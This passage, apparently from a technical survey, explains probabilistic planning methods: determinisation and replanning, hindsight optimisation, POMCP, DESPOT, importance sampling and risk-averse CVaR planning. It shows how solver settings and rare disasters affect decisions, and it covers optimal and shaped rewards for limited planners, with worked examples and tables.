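Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out which problems put a replanner at a disadvantage. They called such problems *probabilistically interesting*. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, a plain-language summary of their work, lists three conditions:

1. More than one path leads from the start to the goal.
2. The agent's choices affect which path it follows, so the difference isn't just luck.
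3. There is a dead end that the agent can make less likely by choosing a different action, while still having some chance of reaching the goal either way.

Their smallest example is a person stuck on a roof whose ladder has fallen. Calling for help always works but takes longer. Climbing down alone takes one step but carries a 40 percent chance of a fatal fall, and both versions of FF-Replan select it.

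Little and Thiebaux also considered a third kind of determinisation, which keeps every outcome but gives it a cost of $-\log p$, where $p$ is its probability. The lowest-cost plan then follows the most probable single sequence of outcomes that reaches the goal. This method chooses to call for help on the roof and takes the safe route in the earlier example. It can still fail, because it counts the probability of only one path to the goal. Suppose one action reaches the goal with probability 0.6, and another has two equally likely outcomes that both reach the goal. The method chooses the first action, because 0.6 is greater than 0.5, even though the second always works. It also ignores the cost of steps, so it would take a safe route of 200 steps to a goal worth 100.

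The conditions support a defence of FF-Replan. If the agent can undo its mistakes, it can plan as if nothing will go wrong and deal with problems when they occur. This also saves the planner from preparing for thousands of accidents that may never happen. In the two-route example, suppose that getting stuck no longer ends the attempt, and that the agent can return to the start in $R$ steps. The expected number of steps by the short route, $C$, satisfies

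$$C = 1 + 0.1(R + C), \qquad \text{so} \qquad C = \frac{1 + 0.1R}{0.9}$$

If the return takes fewer than 8 steps, FF-Replan is right to choose the short route. If it takes 50, the short route averages 6.7 steps instead of 2, a loss of less than 5 points from a goal worth 100. But if it takes 1,000, the average is 112 steps, which loses more points than the goal is worth. The defence therefore holds only if mistakes can be undone quickly.

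In Tireworld with roadside help, the car can always call for a repair, so there are no dead ends, and FF-Replan reached the goal on all 30 attempts. But it did not get a positive score, since a repair costs 100, as much as the goal is worth. Younes and colleagues calculate that taking the direct route and calling for help after every flat has an expected score of −29, compared with about 45 for the best policy. This problem isn't interesting by the three conditions, because they concern the chance of reaching the goal and not the cost of getting there.

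### Putting the probabilities back

Yoon and colleagues suggested a simple fix called *policy rollout*. The planner simulates each available action several times, lets FF-Replan choose the later actions, and picks the action whose runs are shortest on average. In a prototype test on the 2006 version of Exploding Blocksworld, this did significantly better than FF-Replan alone.

Rollout accounts for the chance of getting stuck, but not necessarily for the penalty. Suppose a run that gets stuck counts as lasting until the simulation's time limit. With a limit of 100 steps, the short route averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100, or 10.9 steps, and the planner takes the safe route. With a limit of 10 steps, the short route averages 1.9 steps, and the planner takes it instead. The time limit then acts as the penalty, although it isn't part of the objective.

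*Hindsight optimisation*, also called determinisation in hindsight, uses the probabilities more fully. The planner draws the outcome of every action in advance, as if rolling all the dice before the game, and calls the result a *future*. It draws many futures, finds a plan for each with a classical planner, and averages the costs. If $C(s,F,\pi)$ is the cost of following policy $\pi$ from state $s$ in future $F$, the true value and the hindsight value are

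$$V^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_F\big[C(s,F,\pi)\big], \qquad V^{\text{hind}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_F\big[\min_{\pi} C(s,F,\pi)\big]$$

The hindsight value is calculated as if the agent knew which future was coming and could follow the best plan for it, whereas the true value is based on a single policy for every future. The hindsight cost can therefore be lower than the true cost but never higher, provided that the classical planner finds the best plan for each future.

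The method gives the right answer in the two-route example because it weighs the possible results of the first action by their probabilities, but it can go wrong one step later. Suppose one road reaches the goal with probability 0.7. Another leads to a junction with two doors, and each door independently has a 0.5 chance of leading to the goal and otherwise leads to a trap. The agent can try only one door, so its true chance on this road is 0.5. The method assumes the agent will know which doors are good before it chooses, so it estimates the chance as 0.75 and the planner takes the wrong road. QMDP, the shortcut in ACAS X, makes a similar assumption about hidden states.

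The method is also slow, because the planner must solve a separate problem for each sampled future and each possible result of each action. *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for Online Probabilistic Planning* (Yoon, Ruml and colleagues, 2010) made it faster by considering only actions that begin the plan for at least one sampled future. The paper points out that this can bring back FF-Replan's mistake. Suppose there are ten risky one-step routes, each with a 0.5 chance of success, and one safe route that takes two steps. The safe route begins a plan only in a future where all ten risky routes fail, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. With 30 sampled futures, there is a 97 percent chance that the planner never considers the safe route.

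RFF, which won the 2008 competition, plans for unexpected outcomes before it acts. As Teichteil-Königsbuch, Infantes and Kuter describe in *RFF*, it first uses FF to make a plan based on the most likely outcomes. It then finds states that the agent could reach through other outcomes but has no plan for, and uses FF to plan from each one. It repeats this until the chance of reaching a state without a plan, estimated by simulation, is below a set threshold.

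The "low probability of failure" in the article's subtitle is the probability of having to replan, not of missing the goal. In the two-route example, RFF's first plan takes the short route and has a 10 percent chance of getting stuck. RFF would accept this plan if the threshold were 20 percent. Teichteil-Königsbuch and colleagues acknowledge that RFF doesn't maximise reward or handle dead ends. They suggest using a version of FF that accounts for costs, which would find lower-cost paths but still not the best policy.

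### Explicit rewards and tree search

Competition organisers responded to the success of determinisation by setting more probabilistically interesting problems. In 2011 they also replaced PPDDL with RDDL, the language that gives the reward its own line. Planners then usually had to collect as much reward as possible in a fixed number of steps, so they could no longer do well just by finding a path to a goal.

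| Year | Winner | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | FF-Replan | classical planning and replanning |
| 2006 | FPG | reinforcement learning |
| 2008 | RFF | classical plans joined into a policy |
| 2011 | PROST | tree search |
| 2014 | PROST | tree search |
| 2018 | PROST-DD | tree search |
| 2023 | DiSProD | gradient-based search |

PROST uses Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of each action from many simulated runs. Geißer, Speck and Keller explain in *An Analysis of the Probabilistic Track of the IPC 2018* that PROST still uses determinisation to get starting values for its actions, by searching a version of the problem with only the most likely outcomes. PROST-DD also starts from a simplified problem, and one of its two versions ignores outcomes with a probability below 0.5.

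In the two-route example, such a first guess would be 99 for the short route and 98 for the safe one, the same mistake that FF-Replan makes. But about one in ten simulated runs would then get stuck, so the penalty would matter again if the planner had time for enough runs. Its estimate for the short route would fall towards 89, or towards −11 with a penalty of 1,000, and it would switch to the safe route.

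Several of the 2018 problems depended on such penalties. One was based on the red-finned blue-eye, an endangered Australian fish. The planner had to remove an invasive species or move the fish between springs, and it received a disproportionately large penalty if the fish died out. No planner was best in every domain, and only about five points separated the top three.

The most recent probabilistic competition, in 2023, moved to problems with continuous quantities, such as steering drones or controlling reservoirs. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) reports that DiSProD won. DiSProD carries a probability distribution over states forward from one step to the next, instead of drawing random outcomes. It then improves the plan using gradients, which show how a small change in each action would affect the expected reward.

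Of the competition's 29 registered entrants, four qualified, and only DiSProD's team submitted a final program that the organisers could evaluate. The organisers compared DiSProD with two versions of their own planner, JaxPlan, on 40 tasks. Counting ties, DiSProD came first on 18 tasks, the JaxPlan version that optimises a fixed sequence of actions came first on 15, including all five car-racing tasks, and the version that trains a neural network as its policy came first on 10.

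## POMCP and DESPOT: planning from random samples

PROST plans with access to the true state. POMCP and DESPOT extend its use of simulated runs to POMDPs, where the state is hidden. Both take the reward as a separate input and, unlike FF-Replan, account for probabilities. But both have settings outside the reward that can change which action they choose, and their random samples can miss a rare disaster.

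### How POMCP searches

*Monte-Carlo planning in large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) introduced POMCP, short for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning. Its world model is a simulator, so nobody has to write out the probabilities. The simulator is a program that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state, an observation and a reward.

POMCP stores its belief as a collection of sampled states, called *particles*. If 850 of 1,000 particles have the tiger on the left, the belief that it is on the left is 0.85. After each real action and observation, POMCP picks a particle at random, simulates the action, and keeps the new state only if the simulated observation matches the real one. It repeats this until it has enough particles. Suppose half the particles have the tiger on the left, and the agent listens and hears a growl from the left. The simulated growl matches in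 85 percent of simulations from those particles and 15 percent of simulations from the others. The new particles are therefore split 85 to 15, the same result Bayes' rule gives.

To choose an action, POMCP builds a tree of possible histories, meaning sequences of actions and observations, by repeating four steps:

1. Draw a particle as the starting state.
2. Move down the tree, choosing each action with the formula below and letting the simulator supply the observation and reward.
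3. On reaching a history that isn't in the tree, add it, then finish the run with a simple default policy, such as random actions.
4. Add up the discounted rewards and update the average for each action taken along the way.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average utility. Each outcome occurs in about the same fraction of simulations as its probability, so with enough simulations the averages approach the true expected utilities.

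POMCP works on problems far too large for exact solvers. Silver and Veness tested it on a problem in which a robot looks for valuable rocks. With four seconds of computation per move, and helped by hand-written advice about which actions to prefer, it matched the results of a leading offline solver that ran for 1,000 seconds. They also used it to plan for a version of Pac-Man with hidden ghosts and about $10^{56}$ states.

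### The exploration constant

In step 2, POMCP chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$V(ha) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(ha)}}$$

This formula is called UCB, for *upper confidence bound*. $V(ha)$ is the average total reward from taking $a$ after history $h$, $N(h)$ is the number of simulations that have reached $h$, and $N(ha)$ is the number of those that then took $a$. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried actions, so that one unlucky result doesn't rule out a good action.

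The constant $c$ sets the size of the bonus, which has to be on the same scale as the rewards. Silver and Veness set it to the difference between the highest and lowest total rewards in some sample runs. If a possible disaster never happens in those runs, $c$ will be too small.

Suppose opening a door is the right choice at some point in the Tiger problem, but the only simulation that has tried it met the tiger and scored −100. Listening has averaged 7 in the other simulations. The search tries opening again by the tenth simulation if $c$ is 110, but not until about the 1,800th if $c$ is 40. The delay does little harm at the top of the tree, which may receive tens of thousands of simulations. A branch further down may receive only a few hundred, so its estimate for opening will stay at −100.

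The right value of $c$ also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change an exact planner's choices, but in POMCP it has the same effect as dividing $c$ by ten.

### Correct rewards with a wrong setting

Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021), in *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, tested what happens when only POMCP's reward range is wrong. They left the rewards in the Tiger problem unchanged and ran POMCP with the correct range of 110 (from −100 to +10) and with ranges of 85, 65 and 40. For each range, they recorded 50 sets of 1,000 runs and compared every decision with an exact solution.

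| Reward range | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| 110 (correct) | 0% |
| 85 | 0.04% |
| 65 | 2.03% |
| 40 | 23.74% |

The original column is headed "% errors" but lists 0.0004, 0.0203 and 0.2374, which must be fractions. The supplement describes one set of runs with a range of 40, in which 637 of 2,659 decisions (24 percent) were wrong.

In some of these errors, the agent opened a door with only a 50 percent chance of finding the treasure, for an expected reward of −45. No value of the tiger penalty could explain that choice, because even if the tiger were harmless, listening once would raise the chance of treasure from 50 to 85 percent and subtract only one point. An auditor who checked every reward in the file would find them all correct and have no reason to expect this behaviour. The fault was in a solver setting that somebody has to choose by hand, as Mazzi and colleagues note.

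A correct change to the objective could cause the same fault. If an engineer raised the tiger's penalty from 100 to 1,000 but left the range at 110, the range would be about a ninth of its correct value of 1,010. That error is larger than the one that produced 24 percent wrong decisions.

Mazzi and colleagues also tested a simulated robot that follows a path with eight segments. Each segment is clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed, and the robot doesn't know which. It earns more for driving fast but loses 100 points for a collision. The researchers set the range to 90 instead of the correct 103. In one decision the robot drove at top speed although its belief was almost evenly divided, with probabilities of 0.335 for clear, 0.331 for lightly obstructed and 0.334 for heavily obstructed. The supplement shows a decision with the same belief at the start of a run, before the robot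 had observed anything.

### Fitting rules to recorded decisions

They found these decisions by comparing the planner's behaviour with a rule that an expert partly specifies. For the Tiger problem, the expert writes that the agent should listen when unsure and open a door when the probability of treasure behind it is at least $x$, where $x$ is above 0.9. The expert doesn't have to know the exact value of $x$, because a logic solver finds the thresholds that match the most recorded decisions within the expert's limits.

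The software then measures how far each remaining decision is from the rule. Some are so close to a threshold that the rule is probably too simple. The software flags the others for a person to inspect. With the range set to 40, the fitted rule was to open a door at a probability of 0.966 or more, so the method flagged decisions to open at 0.86 and at 0.5. In that set of runs, the flags matched the exact solution perfectly. A standard anomaly detection method did much worse, because it looks for unusual decisions, and nearly a quarter of the decisions at this setting were wrong.

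For the robot, 33 of 3,500 decisions broke the fitted rule, and the software flagged four. The problem is too large to solve exactly, so the researchers had to judge these by hand. The rule is also based only on the current segment, so something elsewhere on the path could justify a decision that breaks it. The method can only show that a decision is odd, and somebody still has to work out whether the cause is the reward, the world model or a setting such as $c$.

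### DESPOT and its penalty for large policies

*DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner that draws all its random outcomes before it starts searching, whereas POMCP draws new ones in every simulation. The planner samples $K$ *scenarios* (often 500), each consisting of a starting state drawn from the belief and a list of random numbers that determine the outcome of every later step. Any sequence of actions therefore has one definite result in each scenario.

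DESPOT looks for a single policy that performs well on average across all $K$ scenarios and responds only to what the agent observes, whereas hindsight optimisation finds a separate plan for each sampled future. The search tree contains every action but only the observations that occur in some scenario, so it is much smaller than the full tree. The method is fast enough to have steered a golf cart among pedestrians.

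DESPOT doesn't choose the policy with the highest estimated value. It maximises

$$\hat V_\pi(b) - \lambda|\pi|$$

where $\hat V_\pi(b)$ is the average total reward of policy $\pi$ over the scenarios, $|\pi|$ is the number of decision points in the policy, and $\lambda$ is a setting. The designer of the reward may have no preference for small policies. The penalty is there because a large policy can *overfit*, meaning that it does well in the sampled scenarios by exploiting accidents of the sample.

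Ye and colleagues demonstrated this with an adventurer who is four moves from a treasure worth between 101 and 150 points. Each move has a 50 percent chance of wrecking the vehicle, which subtracts 10 points and ends the trip. The best policy is to stay put. At every step, a noisy sensor reports one of 50 possible values for the treasure, so after one move the 500 scenarios are split among 50 branches of about ten each. In some branches the vehicle happens to survive in most scenarios, so driving on looks safe, and the planner can choose to drive on only in those branches. It wrongly set off in about half of 1,000 trials. With only two possible treasure values, each branch had about 250 scenarios, and the planner always stayed put. With 50 values, adding the size penalty also fixed the problem, raising the average score from −6.06 to 0.

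On the Pac-Man problem, the penalty raised the average score from 270 to 318. But on four of the seven main test problems, the best value of $\lambda$ was zero. Ye and colleagues chose $\lambda$ for each problem by trying five values between 0 and 10 in training runs. Like $c$, $\lambda$ is measured in reward points, so a new reward function may need a new value.

The penalty mostly removes plans for unlikely situations. Where the policy has no decision point, the agent follows a default policy that the designers supply. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and only one of 500 scenarios reaches a certain branch. Ignoring discounting, a decision point there is worth adding only if it improves the result in that scenario by more than 50 points. The agent will therefore follow the default in many rare situations, so an auditor needs to read the default policy as well as the reward.

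### When the disaster isn't in the sample

Suppose a shortcut gains one point but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that subtracts 10,000. Its expected value is 1 − 10, or −9, so an exact planner avoids it. A planner with 500 independent scenarios estimates its value from the number of accidents in the sample:

| Accidents in 500 scenarios | Chance of this sample | Estimated value of the shortcut |
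|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 1 |
| 1 | 30% | −19 |
| 2 or more | 9% | −39 or lower |

The estimates average the correct −9, but the planner acts on one sample at a time. In 61 percent of samples there is no accident, and the planner takes the shortcut. Raising the penalty to a million would change the last two rows but not the first. FF-Replan always ignored such a penalty, whereas this planner takes it into account whenever the sample includes an accident. Reducing the chance that a sample contains no accident to 1 percent would take about 4,600 scenarios. With the 100 scenarios that Ye and colleagues used for Pac-Man, an event this rare would be absent from 90 percent of samples.

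POMCP can run far more simulations, so it will rarely miss such an event altogether. But the event makes $c$ harder to choose. *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events* (Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer, 2017) points out that a rare, large penalty widens the range of rewards and so calls for a large $c$. In parts of the tree where no disaster can happen, the same $c$ wastes simulations on bad actions.

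Kim and colleagues tested this with a repeated choice between two options, which usually scored about −30 and −70. A constant of 50 worked well until they gave both options a 10 percent chance of scoring −1,000. The search then picked the better option only about 60 percent of the time. A constant of 400 worked well with the −1,000 scores but poorly without them. Among other remedies, they proposed letting the search learn which of two constants to use.

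### Sampling disasters more often

A planner can also use *importance sampling*, which samples rare disasters more often than they happen and gives each one less weight to compensate. If $p(s)$ is the true probability of a state and $q(s)$ is the probability of sampling it, each sample gets the weight $p(s)/q(s)$, which keeps the average correct.

Luo, Bai and colleagues added importance sampling to DESPOT in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (2019) and called the result IS-DESPOT. They tested it on a version of the Tiger problem in which the tiger is behind the right-hand door only 1 percent of the time, but opening that door when the tiger is there scores −10,000.

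With 500 scenarios, ordinary DESPOT almost always starts with at least one in which the tiger is on the right. One growl from the left lowers the chance that the tiger is on the right to 0.18 percent. Opening the right door still has an expected reward of about −8, but 41 percent of 500-scenario samples now contain no tiger there, and in those samples opening the door appears to guarantee +10.

IS-DESPOT puts the tiger on the right in 60 percent of its starting samples and gives each of those samples a weight of 1/60. With 32 scenarios it came close to the best possible policy, while ordinary DESPOT did not even with 500. The table gives average total rewards on this and two other problems, with one second of planning per step. The IS-DESPOT figures are for the version that rescales the weights to sum to one.

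| Problem | POMCP | DESPOT | IS-DESPOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger with a rare, large penalty | −5.60 | −2.20 | 3.75 |
| Avoiding a moving obstacle | −4.19 | −1.05 | −0.44 |
| Clearing landmines | −17.11 | −11.09 | −3.69 |

In the landmine problem, the higher score came from setting off fewer mines. In the original Tiger problem, where both positions are equally likely and equally dangerous, importance sampling makes no difference.

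The planner has to know which states to sample more often. Luo and colleagues ran ordinary DESPOT 50,000 times in advance and recorded the total reward that followed from each kind of state. They then set

$$q(s) \propto p(s)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[v \mid s]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(v \mid s)}$$

where $v$ is the total reward from state $s$ onwards. States with large or unpredictable totals get more samples.

This makes the sampling depend on the reward function. In the obstacle problem, the learned formula gave no samples to some states from which a collision was impossible. If an engineer later added a penalty in those states, it would have no effect until somebody repeated the 50,000 runs, because the planner would never sample them. The reward would still be a separate input, but replacing it safely would mean recomputing part of the planner.

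### What the guarantees promise

Proofs show that these planners become nearly optimal with enough computation. Silver and Veness proved that POMCP's estimates converge to the true values as the number of simulations grows, with an average error that shrinks in proportion to $\log N / N$. The proof assumes an exact belief and a suitable value of $c$.

It also doesn't specify how many simulations are enough. In the worst case the number is astronomical, which Ye and colleagues illustrated with a simple problem in which a person on a dark bridge can walk forward, walk back or call for rescue. Walking straight across scores −7.4, and a program could find that plan by checking fewer than 180,000 sequences of moves. POMCP, with one second per step, scored −20 because it called for rescue at once. Its default policy was to call for rescue, and the penalty for calling grows the further the person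 has walked, so walking forward scored poorly in the early simulations. Raising $c$ helped only a little.

Another guarantee covers planners that search every possibility to a fixed depth $D$ and roughly estimate the value beyond it. Ross and colleagues note that this search reduces the error in the estimate. If the estimate is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the value at the top of the tree is wrong by at most $\gamma^D\varepsilon$, because averaging and maximising can't increase the largest error, and each step multiplies it by the discount factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, searching 90 steps ahead lowers this maximum error by 99 percent, but searching five steps lowers it by only 23 percent. In the Pac-Man problem, which has four actions and 1,024 observations, a full search of five steps would involve about $10^{18}$ beliefs. POMCP and DESPOT look about 90 steps ahead by sampling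 a tiny part of the tree, so this bound doesn't cover them.

DESPOT has a bound of its own, which does account for sampling. Ye and colleagues first shift the rewards so that they run from 0 to $R_{\max}$. The largest possible discounted total is then $M = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. For any comparison policy $\pi$ and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, a matching choice of $\lambda$ gives a policy $\hat\pi$ with

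$$V_{\hat\pi} \ge \frac{(1-\alpha)V_\pi - M(E_1 + E_2)}{1+\alpha}$$

The two errors are

$$E_1 = \frac{|\pi|\ln(KD|A||Z|) + \ln(8/\tau)}{\alpha K}, \qquad E_2 = (1-\alpha)\left(\gamma^D + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\tau)}{K}}\right)$$

$E_1$ accounts for overfitting, and $E_2$ accounts for sampling error in the comparison policy's value and for rewards beyond depth $D$. Here $|A|$ and $|Z|$ are the numbers of actions and observations, and the bound fails with probability at most $\tau$. The guaranteed value rises with the number of scenarios and falls with the size of the comparison policy, so the theorem is most useful when a small policy does well.

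With the usual settings, the theorem's guarantee is very weak. One example is the version of the Tiger problem in which play continues after each door is opened, with 500 scenarios, a depth of 90, a discount factor of 0.95 and 95 percent confidence. After the shift, a score of 0 means meeting the tiger at every step. If a policy with five decision points is worth 2,000 on this scale, the theorem guarantees DESPOT only about 200, even with the best choice of $\alpha$, and an agent that lost 90 points at every step would score that much. With a million scenarios, the guarantee would rise to about 1,900.

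Importance sampling improves the results but weakens the bound, because it multiplies $E_1$ and $E_2$ by the largest ratio of $p$ to $q$ at any step, raised to the power $D$. A ratio of 1.1 over 90 steps multiplies them by about 5,300. The evidence for these planners therefore comes from their good scores in tests, which give little information about disasters too rare to occur in those tests.

*Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Barenboim and Indelman, 2025) gives an error bound that holds with certainty and that the planner can compute at any point in its search. In the simplest case, the bound adds up the probability of everything the tree leaves out and assumes the worst possible reward there. If the tree omits a branch with probability 0.001 and rewards can be as low as −10,000, the bound allows for an error of 10 points at each later step. Omitting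 a possible disaster therefore widens the margin of error, which would warn an engineer not to trust the estimate. Computing the bound requires the actual probabilities in the world model, which POMCP's simulator doesn't provide.

Other researchers look for kinds of POMDP that are easier to solve. In *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) consider problems in which, whatever the state, a single observation is enough to guess it correctly with at least some fixed probability. They prove that an algorithm can get within any chosen distance of the best value in time that grows only a little faster than a polynomial. Engineers can check quickly whether a problem meets the condition. The result describes how computing time grows with problem size, but it doesn't show that the algorithm could choose an action within a second.

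### Putting the caution into the cost function

A designer who worries about rare disasters can also change the objective openly. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) replaces the expected cost of each action with its *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost over the worst cases in the current belief. In the original Tiger problem, at a lead of two growls, opening a door has a 3 percent chance of costing 100 and otherwise gains 10, so its expected cost is about −7, a gain. Its average cost over the worst 5 percent of cases is about 56, so a planner using CVaR at that level would keep listening. It would listen again at a lead of three, where an exact planner maximising expected reward opens the door.

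Only the cost calculation changes, so the method works with existing planners, and an auditor can see how cautious the system is meant to be. Pariente and Indelman also prove that the error from sampling future beliefs doesn't grow as the planner becomes more cautious. But the error from representing the belief by particles can grow in inverse proportion to the fraction of cases that count as the worst.

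That second error matters most for rare disasters. Suppose one state in the belief has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a cost of 10,000, and every other state has a cost of zero. The expected cost is 10, and the average over the worst 1 percent of cases is 1,000. But with 500 independently sampled particles, the planner has a 61 percent chance of missing that state, in which case it estimates both figures as zero.

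## Giving a limited planner a different reward from the one its designer wants maximised

Designers can give a planner a reward other than the one they want maximised, only to make up for the planner's weaknesses. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Jonathan Sorg at the University of Michigan turned this practice into a formal problem. In their experiments, planners with limited computing power often did better on the designer's own reward when they maximised a different one.

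### Two rewards for one agent

A designer usually uses the same reward function to judge an agent's behaviour as the agent uses to choose its actions. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), separated these uses by comparing the designer to evolution, which favours animals whose own rewards lead them to succeed. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gives the example of people who still fear a snake after hearing that it is harmless. The fear is useful because people are bad at telling snakes apart.

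For an engineered system, the *optimal reward problem* is to find

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U_{R_O}(h) \;\big|\; h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,\big]$$

Here $R_O$ is the designer's reward, $G(R)$ is the agent acting on reward $R$, and $M$ is its environment. The history $h$ is everything that happens when the agent runs, and $U_{R_O}(h)$ is the total of $R_O$ over $h$. The designer tries each reward in a set $\mathcal{R}$, lets the agent act on it, and keeps the one that gives the highest average $U_{R_O}(h)$.

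If the set of candidate rewards includes the designer's own reward, $R_O$, the best candidate can't score lower than $R_O$ does. An agent that already maximises $R_O$ exactly has nothing to gain from a different reward, so any improvement makes up for some limit of the agent. The engineers who tuned ACAS X worked on an informal version of this problem when they adjusted its costs until the system met separate targets for safety and alerts.

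### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with a coin one step to its left and a parcel four steps to its right. The coin is worth 3, the parcel is worth 20, and every step subtracts 1. Reaching either one ends the trip. Fetching the parcel scores 16 and taking the coin scores 2. A planner that searches only two steps ahead doesn't reach the parcel in its search from the start, so it takes the coin, however much the parcel is worth.

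The designer could add a bonus of 3 for every step to the right. Another option is *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) analysed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. In the corridor there is no discounting, so $\gamma$ is 1. Let the potential be 0 at the start, then 3, 6 and 9 on the next three squares, and 0 at the coin and the parcel. The rewards, including the cost of each step, become:

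| Move | Designer's reward | With the potential | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, along the corridor | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Left, along the corridor | −1 | −4 | −1 |
| Right, onto the parcel | 19 | 10 | 22 |
| Left, onto the coin | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The next table gives the designer's score for the trip when the robot replans after every step:

| Steps the planner looks ahead | Designer's reward | With the potential | With the bonus |
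|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 16 | never finishes |
| 4 or more | 16 | 16 | never finishes |

Both changes fix the problem for the planner that looks two steps ahead. But the bonus makes a planner that looks three steps ahead do worse than before. On the square next to the parcel, it can score 22 by collecting the parcel at once, or 23 by stepping back, returning and collecting it. It steps back, and makes the same choice each time it returns. Sorg describes a simulated bicycle with a similar fault. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

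The potential avoids this because its additions cancel out. Fetching the parcel scores 2 + 2 + 2 + 10, or 16, the same as under the designer's reward. Ng and colleagues proved that additions of this form never change the optimal policy. They also proved that any other change, apart from rescaling the rewards, may alter it unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The proof concerns optimal policies, which a limited planner may not find. In the corridor, the potential changed what the planner did at two and three steps, and this helped because the potential pointed towards the parcel. A badly chosen potential could lead a short-sighted planner away from it.

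### What the best guiding rewards looked like

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested a depth-limited planner on a 3 × 3 grid divided into three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten. The agent may need to look eight steps ahead to see a worm, and a planner with a shorter horizon wanders at random whenever the worm is out of range.

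The researchers added a bonus for actions that the agent hadn't recently taken from its current square, and searched for the best weights. The bonus made the agent explore systematically. At some planning depths, it helped as much as looking two steps further ahead. It made no difference at depth zero, where the agent doesn't plan, or at depth eight and above, where the planner's lookahead already reached every worm.

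Other tests gave the planner an unlimited horizon but a faulty world model. In one, the agent could see the worm only when standing on it. In another, it couldn't tell apart two squares in a dark room. In a third, a fan blew it back in a way the model couldn't represent. The figures are worms eaten per step:

| Test | Random actions | Designer's reward | Best guiding reward found | Reference agent |
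|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Fan | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

In the hidden-worm test, the reference agent maintains a belief about where the worm is. In the other two tests, the reference agent is the best of the agents that avoid the difficult squares.

With the worm hidden, maximising the designer's reward did far worse than acting at random. The best guiding reward weighted eating at 0.147 and neglected actions at 0.989. For the dark room, it weighted eating at 0.267 and being where the world model predicts badly at −0.963, so the agent walked around the room. The weights didn't need to be exact, since a rounded version scored 0.0896 in the dark room and 0.0801 with the fan.

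The best guiding reward can reverse the designer's preferences. Sorg tested an agent that learned by trial and error instead of planning. It could eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use them to catch fish, worth 1 each. It needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. When it had between 12,000 and 25,000 steps in total, the best guiding reward strongly favoured worms and heavily penalised fish, because an agent that spent time learning to fish would have collected less of the designer's reward by the end than one that ate worms.

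### Scoring the states where the search stops

Chess programs have long used another remedy for a short horizon. The planner adds up the rewards up to its horizon, then adds an estimate $L(s)$ of how good the last state is. This is called *leaf evaluation*, because the last states are the leaves of the search tree. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) proves that a guiding reward can do everything leaf evaluation can, and more.

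To reproduce a leaf evaluation, the designer uses $L$ as the potential. Over a plan of $H$ steps, the total reward is then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big[R_O(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \gamma L(s_{t+1}) - L(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t R_O(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \gamma^H L(s_H) - L(s_0)$$

Every $L$ between the first state and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The term $L(s_0)$ is the same for every plan from the current state, so it doesn't affect which plan scores highest. The planner therefore ranks plans by the designer's reward plus the leaf evaluation.

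Leaf evaluation cannot reproduce every effect of a reward. If two plans of equal length lead from the same state to the same final state by different routes, leaf evaluation must add the same amount to both, but a reward can favour one route.

A different reward can help planners that sample. The shortcut described earlier gains one point but has an expected value of −9 because of a rare accident. A planner with 500 scenarios takes it 61 percent of the time, for an average loss of about 5.5 points per trip. If the shortcut rejoins the ordinary road before the search stops, leaf evaluation can't help, because both routes end in the same place in samples without an accident. A guiding reward that subtracts 2 points for entering the shortcut lowers its estimated value in those samples from 1 to −1, so the planner always avoids it.

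The proof that a reward can reproduce any leaf evaluation shows only that the two rank plans the same way. An approximate planner could still act differently on them, because it could react to the constant $L(s_0)$, though Sorg and colleagues report that the three planners they studied act identically on both. A guiding reward also has no advantage over a leaf evaluation when the planner's only fault is a short horizon. If the planner computes every probability exactly up to its horizon, using the true optimal value $V^*$ as the leaf evaluation makes its choices optimal, although a designer who knew $V^*$ for every state would have little need to search.

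### Mazes and Othello

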